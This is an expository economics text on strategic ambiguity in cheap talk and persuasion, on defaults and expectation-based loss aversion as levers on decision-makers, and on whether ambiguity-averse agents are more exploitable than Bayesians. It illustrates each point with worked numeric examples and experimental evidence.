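The politician, the employer and the seller all had to bind themselves to the rules they announced. People who give advice usually can't do this, since nothing stops them from choosing their words after seeing the facts. Ambiguity can still help them, and it sometimes helps their listeners too.

### Why a biased speaker stays imprecise

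Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of nonbinding advice in 1982. Economists call such advice cheap talk because the messages cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. Suppose a department head knows how much a project needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $60,000. A finance manager sets the budget and wants it to match the need, while the head always wants $3,000 more than the need. Each side's loss is the square of the difference, in thousands of dollars, between the budget and the amount that side wants.

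The head can't convey an exact figure, because if the manager believed his figures, he would add 3 to each, she would learn to subtract 3, and he would then add more. But he can credibly name a broad range. In the most informative equilibrium, he says "under 8", "8 to 28" or "over 28", and she grants the midpoint (4, 18 or 44). If the project needs exactly 8, he wants 11, which is 7 away from both 4 and 18, so he gains nothing by naming the wrong range. The ranges get wider towards the top because a head who exaggerates into a wide range gets more than he wants.

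The more the two sides disagree, the fewer ranges the head can use. Once his bias reaches a quarter of the full range, or $15,000 here, the manager learns nothing from him.

### Letting an urn choose the words

*Endogenous Ambiguity in Cheap Talk* (Kellner and Le Quement, 2017) gives the speaker an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. He privately draws a ball and may let its colour determine his wording. The urn represents language whose possible meanings nobody can assign odds to. In 1995, for example, one newspaper read a speech by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US central bank, as doubting a rate cut, while another read it as hinting that a cut was coming.

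One of their equilibria, rescaled to the budget example, divides the range into equal thirds and then splits each third $1,000 below its top. For the lowest third, the head speaks as follows:

| Need | If the ball is red | If the ball is blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | "Low, A" | "Low, B" |
| 19 to 20 | "Low, B" | "Low, A" |

After "Low, A" the manager knows that the need is below 20, but she can't say how likely it is to be in the top sliver. A maxmin manager compares her average loss under the two readings:

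| Budget | Loss if the need is 0 to 19 | Loss if it is 19 to 20 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| 13 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

She grants 13, because any other budget does worse under one of the readings. "Low, B" leaves her with the same two readings, so she grants 13 then too. In general, if a range from *s* to *t* is split at *c*, her budget is

$$a=\frac{s+t+c}{3}$$

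This is above the midpoint whenever *c* is. She protects herself against the narrow range as though it were much more likely than its width implies. The head chose the split so that she adds exactly the $3,000 he wants.

The head sees both the need and the ball before he speaks, but he gains nothing by ignoring the urn, because A and B lead to the same budget. He also gains nothing by naming the wrong third. With a need of 20 he wants 23, which is 10 away from both 13 and 33, the budgets for the bottom and middle thirds. If the manager granted the midpoints 10, 30 and 50 instead, the head would claim that the need was in the middle third, since 30 is closer to 23 than 10 is.

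This is a weaker foundation than commitment. The head has no reason either to follow the urn or to ignore it, and the scheme works only if the manager believes he follows it.

### When the listener gains too

| Kind of talk | Budgets | Manager's average loss | Head's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 300 | 309 |
| Clear ranges | 4, 18 or 44 | 57.3 | 66.3 |
| Ranges with the urn | 13, 33 or 53 | 42.3 | 33.3 |

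The manager gains because she learns more from equal thirds than from the lopsided ranges. The better information reduces her loss by 24, while setting every budget 3 too high adds 9. Given what the head says, a plan to grant 10, 30 and 50 would cut her loss further, to 33.3, but he speaks this way only because she won't follow that plan. Her dynamic inconsistency therefore helps her, and Kellner and Le Quement, in *Modes of ambiguous communication*, describe it as a useful commitment device for the listener.

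Ambiguous talk hurt the receiver in the earlier example, where the adviser named intervals, because that adviser could commit and would otherwise have revealed everything. The department head can't commit, so without ambiguous talk the manager would hear only coarse talk.

Kellner and Le Quement prove that every informative cheap-talk equilibrium in this model has an ambiguous counterpart that both sides prefer. If the urn raises the listener's action by a small amount ε, the speaker behaves as though his bias were *b* − ε, and the ranges become more even. The listener's gain from the more even ranges is roughly proportional to ε, while she loses only ε² from the distortion. Ambiguity can also make communication possible where clear talk would fail. A head who wants between $15,000 and $20,000 too much can convey something with the urn, and if the excess is no more than about $17,000, the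 manager also does better than with no talk.

The head can also use the urn purely for his own benefit. Suppose he splits the whole range once, at 39, and says only A or B. The manager learns nothing useful, but she grants 33 instead of 30 to hedge, which raises her loss from 300 to 309 and lowers his from 309 to 300. Kellner and Le Quement note that this equilibrium disappears if she can decline to listen and foresees how she would react.

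These results can still hold when the manager knows something about the urn, but the effect weakens as she knows more. If she knew that between a quarter and three quarters of the balls were red, the split at 19 would raise her budget only from 10 to about 10.9. The head could raise it to about 12.2 by splitting the range near 16.5 instead. A Bayesian manager who thought both colours equally likely would stay at 10, and the head would have to go back to clear ranges.

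### Noise, and vague views of the world

Vagueness can reduce a conflict of interest even if nobody is averse to ambiguity. *Noisy Talk* (Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that sometimes replaces the speaker's message with a random one. If the manager thinks a message has a one-in-ten chance of being an error, she puts a weight of 0.9 on the average need it would normally indicate and 0.1 on the overall average. After "under 8" she grants 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · 30 = 6.6 instead of 4, which makes the head more willing to admit to a low need. After "over 28" her budget falls from 44 to 42.6, so noise doesn't push every action his way as the urn does. The noise must also come from outside, because a speaker who could send a clean message would do so.

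Vagueness is harder to explain when the speaker and listener have the same interests. In a 2009 paper, the economist Barton Lipman asked why language is vague. Nobody can say, for example, at what height a person becomes "tall". A speaker who varied the cutoff at random would do no better on average than one who used the best single cutoff. Lipman concludes that vagueness can be efficient only if the speaker's own view of the world is vague. The urn gives a different reason for vagueness, but it applies only when people disagree about what to do.

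In *Modes of ambiguous communication*, the speaker's view is vague in roughly Lipman's sense, because neither side has a single prior about the state. For example, a doctor may not know how common a disease is. When a test is inconclusive, the doctor may hedge by randomizing, with known odds, between recommending treatment and advising against it. A patient with identical preferences may face so much ambiguity after either recommendation that she hedges again instead of following it. Two messages then aren't enough to carry out the doctor's preferred rule, but they can be if the patient's preferences differ somewhat from the doctor's.

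Ambiguity about the world can help or hurt a speaker. *Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (Li, 2022) considers a listener who is unsure how the state is distributed. If she knows nothing about the distribution, she picks the midpoint of whatever range the speaker names. Suppose the listener is a manager and the speaker is a head who wants more. If needs cluster near the bottom of each range, the manager would grant less than the midpoint if she knew this, so her ignorance helps the head and lets him convey more information. If needs cluster near the top, her ignorance hurts him. Li shows that every distribution under which ambiguity helps the speaker has a mirror image under which it harms him. The listener also acts as she would have planned to, so these effects don't depend on dynamic inconsistency.

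### What people do with ambiguous messages

In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) put 119 students in the manager's position, with a computer as the speaker. The computer drew a number between 0 and 100, and subjects earned more the closer they guessed. One message meant that the number was below 50. If the number was above 50, the computer sent one of two symbols to show which side of a cut it fell on. The cut was 54, 64, 86 or 96, and the colour of a ball drawn from an urn determined which symbol meant which side. Some subjects knew that the urn was half red and half blue, while others knew nothing about its mix.

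A Bayesian who thinks the colours equally likely guesses 75 after either symbol, wherever the cut is. A maxmin subject with the unknown urn should guess 70 when the cut is 64, and 80 when it is 86. But people may also guess closer to the cut simply because they have just seen it, an effect called anchoring. Kellner and colleagues measured anchoring with extra tasks in which the cut was visible but irrelevant.

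Kellner and colleagues focused on the 48% of subjects who reliably gave the Bayesian answer to simple messages. Among the ambiguity-averse subjects in this group who faced the unknown urn, raising the cut by one point raised the guess by 0.126 points (standard error 0.061), after allowing for anchoring. Moving the cut from 64 to 86 therefore raised guesses by about 2.8 points, compared with the 10 that maxmin predicts. Anchoring had an effect of similar size. They suggest that subjects may have perceived less ambiguity than the model assumes, or that some stuck to their original plans.

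The evidence that ambiguity aversion caused the shift is less certain. For ambiguity-averse subjects who knew the urn was half and half, the estimate is 0.096 (standard error 0.078), which is not significantly different from zero but isn't clearly different from 0.126 either. The estimate for ambiguity-neutral subjects with the unknown urn is close to zero, but it is based on only 30 guesses and has a standard error of 0.248. Subjects who were worse at Bayesian updating also responded to the cut, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

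In that experiment the messages were useful overall, since they always showed whether the number was above or below 50. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested messages that can only hurt an ambiguity-averse listener. They had 91 Princeton undergraduates value a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. The subjects then received a message naming the ball's colour, which was true or false depending on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. As with the politician's revealing test, either message should turn a known probability of ½ into a range. A maxmin subject who considers every composition of the bag possible should then value the bet at nothing and pay to avoid the message.

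Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects, 57% didn't change their valuation in response to the message, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. About half put no value on receiving the message, and 37% preferred to avoid it. These subjects were clearly averse to ambiguity in the ordinary sense, since the median among them valued a bet on an urn of unknown mix $2.50 less than the same bet on an urn of known mix. Of the 17 ambiguity-seeking subjects, 59% raised their valuation. The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), reports the same main result.

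Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. Subjects may form the best plan beforehand and keep to it, or they may decide whether a message is worth processing and ignore it if it can only harm them. They didn't ignore every message, since 34% of the ambiguity-averse subjects raised their valuation after the message when the payoff urn was itself ambiguous. Complexity is an unlikely explanation, because it should have made these subjects value the bet less.

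*A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) found that people avoided information, but the information was truthful and clear. According to Kellner and colleagues, subjects chose between two similar options and saw a signal under both. The signal affected payoffs only under the second option, which paid slightly more in every state. Subjects preferred the first option, and they avoided the signal altogether when they could. The later version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (Pasichnichenko and Kops), reports that information has negative value when it makes hedging impossible, as the news "not yellow" did in the three-colour urn. The effect was correlated with ambiguity aversion, but information of ambiguous reliability didn't reproduce it.

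Other experiments suggest that neither maxmin nor Bayesian updating captures well how people respond to ambiguous information. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2023) gave subjects signals that were always informative, but to an unknown degree, and found that this ambiguity made the subjects' updating less Bayesian. Shishkin and Ortoleva discuss a 2019 paper by Yucheng Liang, which found that people react too little to uncertain information, especially when the news is good.

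### What this means for ambiguous persuasion

These results count against making the politician's trial ambiguous. Her unambiguous trial already preserves the status quo 75% of the time, so an ambiguous one would do better only if more than three quarters of voters switched to the status quo after an ambiguous message. If the only voters to switch were the 31% who resemble the ambiguity-averse subjects who marked down their bets, the ambiguous trial would do much worse. Betting on a coloured ball is different from voting, and 35 subjects is a small sample, but the messages have the same structure in both cases. Bose and Renou's mediator has a similar problem, because flexible players who ignored the letters A and B would keep lying.

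If the physician in the two-drug case kept to her plan and prescribed the generic after every discouraging message, the company would earn about 0.3 from the coloured messages, compared with ½ from its best unambiguous study.

Vague talk would still help the department head if the manager moved only 30% as far as maxmin predicts, roughly as the subjects of Kellner and colleagues did. With ranges of 0 to 10, 10 to 30 and 30 to 60, he could raise each budget by almost $500. The manager's loss would fall from 57.3 to about 50, and his own from 66.3 to about 56. But he would need to know how strongly she reacts, and none of these experiments tested whether a human speaker would use the urn or whether a listener would believe that he had. Lang and Wasser (2026), in *Benefits and Challenges of Ambiguous Product Information*, regard all three experiments as support for their own model, in which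 ambiguous signals typically benefit the buyer who receives them. For example, ambiguity can lower what the buyer is willing to pay, which leads the seller to cut the price.

If listeners carry out their plans, a sender who can commit can still sometimes gain from ambiguity, but only when the listener has more than two actions. Cheng and colleagues show that she must also be able to split an experiment into two that she and the listener rank in the same order. If she can split her best unambiguous experiment this way and is neutral towards ambiguity, she can use ambiguity to benefit both herself and the listener.

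## How do defaults and expectations become levers on an agent?

A designer who cannot make evidence or terms ambiguous may still be able to choose the agent's starting point. An agent can become attached to an option preselected for it or to an outcome it expects. Ambiguity can cause this attachment, because the agent can't be sure a change would be better. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses from a reference point more heavily than gains, can cause it even when the agent knows every probability.

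### Inertia under ambiguity

An agent with the inertia described in Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* leaves its default only if the move is better under every one of its priors. Suppose option A pays $10 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise, while option B pays $5 for certain. The agent values money in proportion to its amount and knows only that the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

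| Default | Gain from switching if the probability is 0.3 | Gain if it is 0.7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | −$2 | Keeps A |
| B | −$2 | $2 | Keeps B |

The agent keeps whichever option is the default unless someone pays it $2 to switch, so whoever sets the default determines the choice without paying anything. The setter can also make the default worse. If A is the default, the agent will accept a fee of almost $2 to keep it, because A might still be worth $7. If the true probability is 0.3, the agent then ends up with about $1 on average when it could have had $5.

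The default doesn't affect a maxmin agent that compares final positions. It values A at $3 and B at $5, so it takes B either way. But if it evaluates the gain or loss from switching, the worst case is a $2 loss in either direction, so it refuses both swaps, as Bewley's agent does. Someone who can get a maxmin agent to think in terms of changes can therefore use defaults to influence its choice in the same way.

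Bewley regards inertia as reasonable behaviour. The central problem of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality. The agent in the example never takes an option that it ranks below another, because it cannot rank A and B. The harm to the agent is visible only when its choices are compared with an outside benchmark, such as the true probability.

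### A default can steer an agent that leaves it

Bewley starts from an agent that cannot rank every pair of options and adds inertia. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, instead starts from status quo bias. The main axiom is that an agent that would give up one option for another must strictly prefer the second once it is the status quo. Together with more standard axioms, this implies that the agent acts as if it had a set of priors and leaves its status quo only for something better under all of them.

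In one version of the model, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian when it has no default. When it has one, it uses the set of priors to decide which options are safe to move to, and then picks among those with its single prior. Suppose that prior gives the event a probability of 0.5, and two more options are available:

| Option | Pays if the event occurs | Pays otherwise | Value at 0.5 | Value from 0.3 to 0.7 |
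|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $0 | $5 | $3 to $7 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| C | $12 | $0 | $6 | $3.60 to $8.40 |
| D | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |

Without a default, the agent chooses C. It also chooses C if A is the default, since C is better than A under every prior. But if B is the default, the agent chooses D, because C might be worse than B and only D is better than B under every prior. A seller who earns more on D can therefore sell it by preselecting B, even though nobody ends up with B.

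The agent also demands a large premium for leaving a safe default. If B is the default and D is unavailable, the agent will take a bet on the event only if it pays at least $16.67, which makes the bet worth $8.33 by the agent's best estimate. Ortoleva suggests this could help explain why investors appear implausibly averse to risk.

However, status quo bias doesn't require ambiguity. Ortoleva's axioms build on *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005), in which an agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better on all of several criteria. A tenant who moves only to a flat that is both cheaper and closer to work behaves this way without facing unknown odds.

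The experimental evidence fits these models only partly. Ortoleva cites a 2006 experiment by Roca and colleagues, who gave subjects an ambiguous bet and offered to exchange it for an unambiguous one. Subjects tended to keep the ambiguous bet, which Bewley's model predicts but a maxmin agent comparing final positions would not do. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports a bias toward the status quo when exactly one of the two options was ambiguous, whichever was the default. It concludes that neither Bewley's model nor loss aversion predicts these findings, and suggests that people may cling to the status quo when the alternative is very different from it.

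### Attachment when the odds are known

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed the standard model of expectation-based loss aversion in 2006. A person's utility is the ordinary value of an outcome, plus or minus an amount that depends on how the outcome compares with what she recently expected. A gain of $1 relative to her expectation adds a further η to her utility, and a loss of $1 subtracts a further ηλ, where λ is greater than 1. With η = 1 and λ = 3, values that fit experimental evidence, losing $1 lowers her utility by 1 + 3 = 4, while gaining $1 raises it by 1 + 1 = 2.

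If she expects to keep her default, she resists giving it up, even for a slightly better bet. Suppose she knows the event's probability is 0.52, so A is worth $5.20 on average. If she expects B, taking A is worth 0.52 · (10 + 5) − 0.48 · 15 = 0.6 to her, and keeping B is worth 5. If she expects A, keeping it is worth about 0.2 and swapping it for B is worth −0.4.

| Agent | Unknown odds, default A | Unknown odds, default B | Known 0.52, default A | Known 0.52, default B |
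|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with an estimate of 0.52 | A | A | A | A |
| Maxmin, comparing final positions | B | B | A | A |
| Bewley | A | B | A | A |
| Loss-averse with an estimate of 0.52 | A | B | A | B |

Telling the agent the odds therefore removes Bewley's inertia but not loss aversion, so sellers can exploit a loss-averse buyer even if they publish all their probabilities.

### Random sales

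*Regular prices and sales* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) shows that a monopolist can profit by randomizing its price even though its costs and the buyer's value never change. The buyer learns the price distribution, forms a plan, and then sees the price. She can choose only a plan that she knows she will carry out, given the expectations it creates. If several plans qualify, she picks the one she likes best before seeing the price.

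The mechanism is easiest to see if she is loss-averse about the product but not about money. Let *v* be the product's value to her and *q* the probability with which she expected to buy it. Buying gives her *v* plus a gain relative to the chance of going without, while leaving empty-handed is a loss relative to the chance of having it. She therefore buys at price *p* if

$$p\le\frac{1+\eta+\eta(\lambda-1)q}{1+\eta}\,v$$

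With η = 1 and λ = 3, the most she will pay is (1 + *q*)*v*, which is higher if she had thought she was more likely to buy.

Suppose the product is worth $100 to the buyer. At a fixed price, the seller can charge no more than $100, because the buyer can plan not to buy at a higher price and stick to that plan. Now suppose the seller commits to tossing a fair coin and charging either $100 or $150.

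1. If the price turns out to be $100, she buys even if she had expected not to.
2. She knows this, so she must expect to buy at least half the time.
3. With that expectation, her limit is at least $150, so she also buys at the high price (the model breaks ties in favour of buying).

The buyer always buys and pays $125 on average for something worth $100. Beforehand, she would prefer to expect nothing and never buy, which is worth $0 to her instead of −$25. She cannot carry out that plan, because when she sees the $100 price she takes her expectations as given and ignores how her willingness to buy shaped them.

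The seller can earn even more by using more prices. Suppose it charges $100, $110 and so on up to $190, each a tenth of the time. Accepting each price raises how often she expects to buy, which is enough to make her accept the next one. She therefore buys at every price and pays $145 on average.

Loss aversion about money makes the seller's task harder, since an unplanned payment is a loss to the buyer. The lowest sale price then has to fall to $50. In the seller's best scheme, sale prices range from $50 to about $81, and the rest of the time the product sells at a single regular price of roughly one and a half times its value to the buyer. She would refuse the regular price if she hadn't planned to pay it, but she plans to pay it because she dislikes not knowing whether she will get the product. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that, for any degree of loss aversion, the average price is still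 above her value, and that she would be better off planning never to buy.

None of this involves ambiguity, but it depends on several conditions. The seller must commit to the sales, because once the buyer expects a sale, the seller would rather charge the regular price. The buyer must also feel gains and losses on the product and the money separately. If she felt them only on the whole transaction, she would never pay more than $100. If seeing the price takes enough effort, she can stay at home. If two sellers with the same costs announce their price distributions before she chooses where to shop, both charge a fixed price equal to cost, because she would avoid a seller who planned to manipulate her.

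Evidence on the size of the attachment effect is mixed. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite an experiment by Ericson and Fuster in which people who expected an 80–90% chance of getting an object would pay 20–30% more for it than people who expected a 10–20% chance. A similar experiment by Smith found no effect. The formula above, with λ = 3, predicts an increase of about 60%. If the true increase is 25%, a coin toss between prices of $100 and about $119 would still work, and the buyer would pay about $109 on average.

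### The bargain that sells out

A shop can create the same uncertainty by stocking too little of a discounted product. *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (Rosato, 2016) gives an example, which we restate in dollars as a sale of two televisions. The buyer has η = 1 and λ = 3 and is now loss-averse about money too.

| Television | Value to the buyer | Cost to the shop | Price | Buyer's chance of getting this offer |
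|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $300 | $180 | $150 | 1/4 |
| Plainer | $200 | $100 | $300 | 3/4 |

The shop sells the better television below cost and charges $100 more for the plainer one than it is worth to the buyer. If it sold the better one to everybody for $300, it would earn $120 per buyer. With the limited bargain, it earns ¼ · (−30) + ¾ · 200 = $142.50.

The buyer knows both prices and the chance of getting the bargain. Beforehand, he can work out what each plan is worth to him, including the gains and losses he will feel:

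| Plan | Average value minus price | Average gains and losses felt | Total | Can he stick to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Buy only the bargain | $37.50 | −$168.75 | −$131.25 | Yes |
| Buy the bargain, or else the plainer one | −$37.50 | −$93.75 | −$131.25 | Yes |

He would prefer to stay away and expect nothing. But if he had planned not to buy and then found the bargain on the shelf, buying the television would give him a surplus of $150 and a felt gain of $300, offset by a felt loss of 3 · $150 = $450 from the payment. That leaves him indifferent, and the model assumes he buys when indifferent. The shop sets the bargain price at this threshold so that he can't stick to a plan not to buy, which is the only plan that would protect him.

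At the plainer television's price, he is indifferent between the other two plans, and he again chooses to buy. When the bargain is gone, paying $300 for the plainer television feels bad, but going home with nothing feels worse. Even counting only value minus price, he loses $37.50 on average.

US advertising rules allow such offers if the shop discloses that supplies are limited. Rosato argues that the rule may harm buyers, because a credible announcement of the odds creates the expectation. The studies Rosato reviews are consistent with this. Between 30% and 80% of customers, depending on the product and the shop, buy a substitute when something is out of stock. They are more willing to if the missing item was on sale or if the shop had announced that quantities were limited. Hunger, habit or the inconvenience of another trip could also explain why people buy substitutes, so these figures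 don't measure loss aversion.

Later work also complicates the effect on welfare. In the model of *Loss-leading in vertical markets*, manufacturers respond to understocked bargains by raising wholesale prices, and the resulting double markup may leave consumers better off.

### Keeping buyers uninformed until they are attached

A seller can also shape expectations through advertising, by deciding what buyers learn before they shop. Heiko Karle and Heiner Schumacher studied this in 2017. Suppose a coat suits half of all buyers, who value it at $120, while the other half value it at $80. Again, assume that buyers are loss-averse about the coat but not about money.

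If an advertisement tells all buyers beforehand whether the coat suits them, the seller's best fixed price is $80, and everybody buys. If buyers find out only when they try the coat on, the seller can charge $120. Every buyer then expects to buy at least half the time, because the coat may turn out to suit her. When it doesn't, buying it gives her a utility of 80 + 40 − 60 = 60 before payment, which is the coat's ordinary value, plus a gain over having nothing, minus a loss compared with a coat that suits her. Leaving without it gives her −180. With η = 1, paying $120 lowers her utility by 240, exactly the difference between 60 and −180, so she buys.

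The seller earns $120 per buyer instead of $80, and on average buyers pay $20 more than the coat is worth to them. Each buyer knows the odds from the start and learns the truth before she pays. The drug company that used ambiguous evidence had to keep the physician unsure what a result meant, whereas this seller only has to delay a clear answer.

### How strong are default effects in practice?

Researchers have found that people tend to keep the default in US retirement plans, household electricity contracts and car insurance, among other settings. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies of default effects and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, with wide variation between studies. By a standard conversion, that effect would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%.

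Most of the recent dispute is about nudges, a broader category that includes defaults and other changes to how choices are presented. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, a meta-analysis in PNAS put the average effect of nudges at *d* = 0.43. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and two reanalyses tried to correct for this. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), one put the corrected average at about zero and the other, by Maier and colleagues, at *d* = 0.04. By the same conversion, the uncorrected average would raise a share of 50% to about 69%, and Maier and colleagues' corrected average would raise it to about 52%. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a newer analysis that combines 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and some 30 million participants. It also finds a small positive average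 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction.

An average near zero across all nudges is compatible with large effects from some of them. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, writing that they would now add "overall" to their title, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". Data Colada argues that averaging such different interventions produces a meaningless number. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarizes research on cutting meat consumption in canteens and similar settings, where changing the default was the only type of nudge that worked well. The corrected averages are therefore weak evidence against default effects, but publication bias may still have inflated the figure of 0.68.

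People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as advice, so even a large default effect doesn't show that ambiguity or loss aversion caused it. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, point out that an employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept the default contribution if a benevolent administrator set it to what most people choose. A setter with opposing interests can exploit employees who treat the default as evidence about the best choice, even if those employees are averse to neither ambiguity nor losses.

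## Is an ambiguity-averse agent easier to exploit than a Bayesian one?

Many of the devices for exploiting ambiguity-averse agents stop working once the agent has a single prior, which suggests that Bayesians are harder to exploit. Some philosophers and economists also argue that ambiguity aversion leads to bad decisions even when nobody is trying to take advantage of it. But designers have effective ways of exploiting Bayesians too, and in some markets ambiguity aversion leaves an agent better off.

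### Two bets that pay for certain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone offering an agent two bets in a row on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and will learn nothing about H between the offers. The last column assumes that the agent's priors for H range from 10% to 80%.

| | If H is true | If H is false | A Bayesian accepts if H's probability is | Worst-case value |
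|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | below 60% | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | above 40% | −$7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | anything | $5 |

A Bayesian accepts at least one bet, because every probability is either below 60% or above 40%. The agent with a range of priors may refuse both if it judges each separately, and so miss a certain $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. Rules that let an agent refuse any bet on which its priors disagree allow it to do so. A stricter rule could require the agent to act on the midpoint of its range, 45%. But the agent would then value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and Elga sees little point in having a range that produces such exact prices.

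Elga first counted maxmin among the rules that fail, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maxmin agent that looks ahead takes both bets. If it already holds A, adding B raises its worst case from −$5 to $5, so it would accept B. If it has refused A, it would refuse B too. So when it is offered A, it is choosing between $5 for certain and nothing.

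Foresight alone does not get the $5 for an agent with Bewley's inertia. Once it holds A, adding B changes its expected payoff by somewhere between −$7.50 and $10, so it stays with A alone. It foresees this and refuses A too, because A alone might be worse than nothing. It gets the $5 only if it compares complete plans at the start and sticks to the best one. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues against Elga that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

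Even an agent that refuses both bets has not been exploited, because it has only forgone a gain. A sure loss would require it to give up something it already has. Nobody trying to make money from the agent would offer both bets, since they would have to pay the $5 if it accepted.

Suppose the same agent owns one ticket that pays $100 if H is true and another that pays $100 if H is false. Together they are worth exactly $100. If the agent values each ticket separately, at its worst-case value, it will sell the first for $11 and the second for $21, and end up with $32. A maxmin agent that considers everything it owns would demand at least $80 for the first ticket, because selling it leaves only the second, which is worth $20 in the worst case. The sure loss therefore comes from combining ambiguity aversion with evaluating trades one at a time. A Bayesian who cares only about expected money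 can safely evaluate trades this way, since his values for the two tickets always add up to $100.

### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, make a broader case against ambiguity aversion. Their argument, which they work through with numbers in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), has five steps:

1. A choice is rational only if the agent would still stand by it after seeing everything it implies.
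2. The usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment violate the sure-thing principle, so an agent who makes them and updates only on facts will sometimes abandon its own plans.
3. The agent can fail to foresee this, plan around it, or change how it updates so that it keeps to its plans.
4. Each of these leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd.
5. Ellsberg's choices are therefore mistakes.

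The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein support with the earlier three-colour urn arrangement. The arrangement pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told "not yellow" and can then bet on red or black. The agent's switch from black to red cuts the arrangement's worst-case value from $67 to $33.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can again suffer a sure loss. It pays a fee to enter the arrangement and ends up with a "red or yellow" bet it could have had for free.

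An agent that does foresee the switch avoids this, but it will pay up to $33 to place its bet before hearing whether the ball is yellow. Someone who controls that information could therefore get the agent to pay not to hear it. A Bayesian making the same decision would pay nothing, because he can't expect free information to make his choice worse.

Finally, suppose the agent updates in whatever way makes it follow its plan, and that it can now buy the $100 prize on yellow beforehand. At $30 it buys the prize and plans to bet on black, but at $35 it declines and plans to bet on red. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent faces the same choice in both cases, yet it bets on black if it bought the prize and on red if it didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk cost fallacy.

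Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that an agent who fails to foresee the switch is not rational, but defends one who foresees it and chooses the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Siniscalchi argues that this agent pays not to receive information because betting early lets it commit to black, not because it dislikes information. If it could bind itself to any plan, information would never hurt it, because it could always commit to ignoring what it learned.

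Siniscalchi adds that the news in this example was useless to begin with, since the same final bets were available without it. In his variant, an agent without the news must bet on either "red or yellow" or black alone, and the better bet is worth $33. With the news, it could bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and collect the yellow prize if it is, which would be worth $67. But the agent would switch to red after hearing "not yellow", so the news adds nothing, and the agent would pay neither to get it nor to avoid it. Siniscalchi also has a richer example in which information keeps some of its value even though the agent can't commit to a plan.

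This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't protect the agent from exploitation. The agent still pays up to $33 not to hear the news, and if the person it pays is the only source of that news, it would have been better off never meeting them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they carry their caution from ordinary life into the laboratory. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, but nobody has rigged the laboratory urns. If this is right, ambiguity aversion is a mistake in the laboratory but may be sensible when dealing with an opponent.

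### How sellers strip a Bayesian of his rent

A designer can also profit from a Bayesian without hiding anything, as the politician does with her unambiguous trial. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that a seller can often take the entire surplus from a Bayesian buyer whose value is correlated with something the seller can observe.

Suppose half of all buyers value a good at $40 and half at $20. The seller will later learn whether a rival is of type X or Y, and the buyer's own value tells him something about this. The seller charges the value he reports and attaches a side bet to the lower report:

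| Reported value | Such a buyer's probability of X | Price | Side bet if X | Side bet if Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 2/3 | $40 | None | None |
| $20 | 1/3 | $20 | −$40 | $20 |

A $20 buyer breaks even on the bet. A $40 buyer who claims to value the good at $20 saves $20 on the price but loses ⅔ · 40 − ⅓ · 20 = $20 on the bet, so he gains nothing by lying. The seller earns $30 on average, compared with $20 at the best fixed price, and no buyer keeps any surplus.

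This works when no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Guo's $20 buyer violated this condition, so the seller had to hide the direction of the bets. The bets can also be hard to enforce. An honest $20 buyer pays $60 in total if the rival turns out to be X, and a buyer who can't afford that, or dislikes risk, will want compensation.

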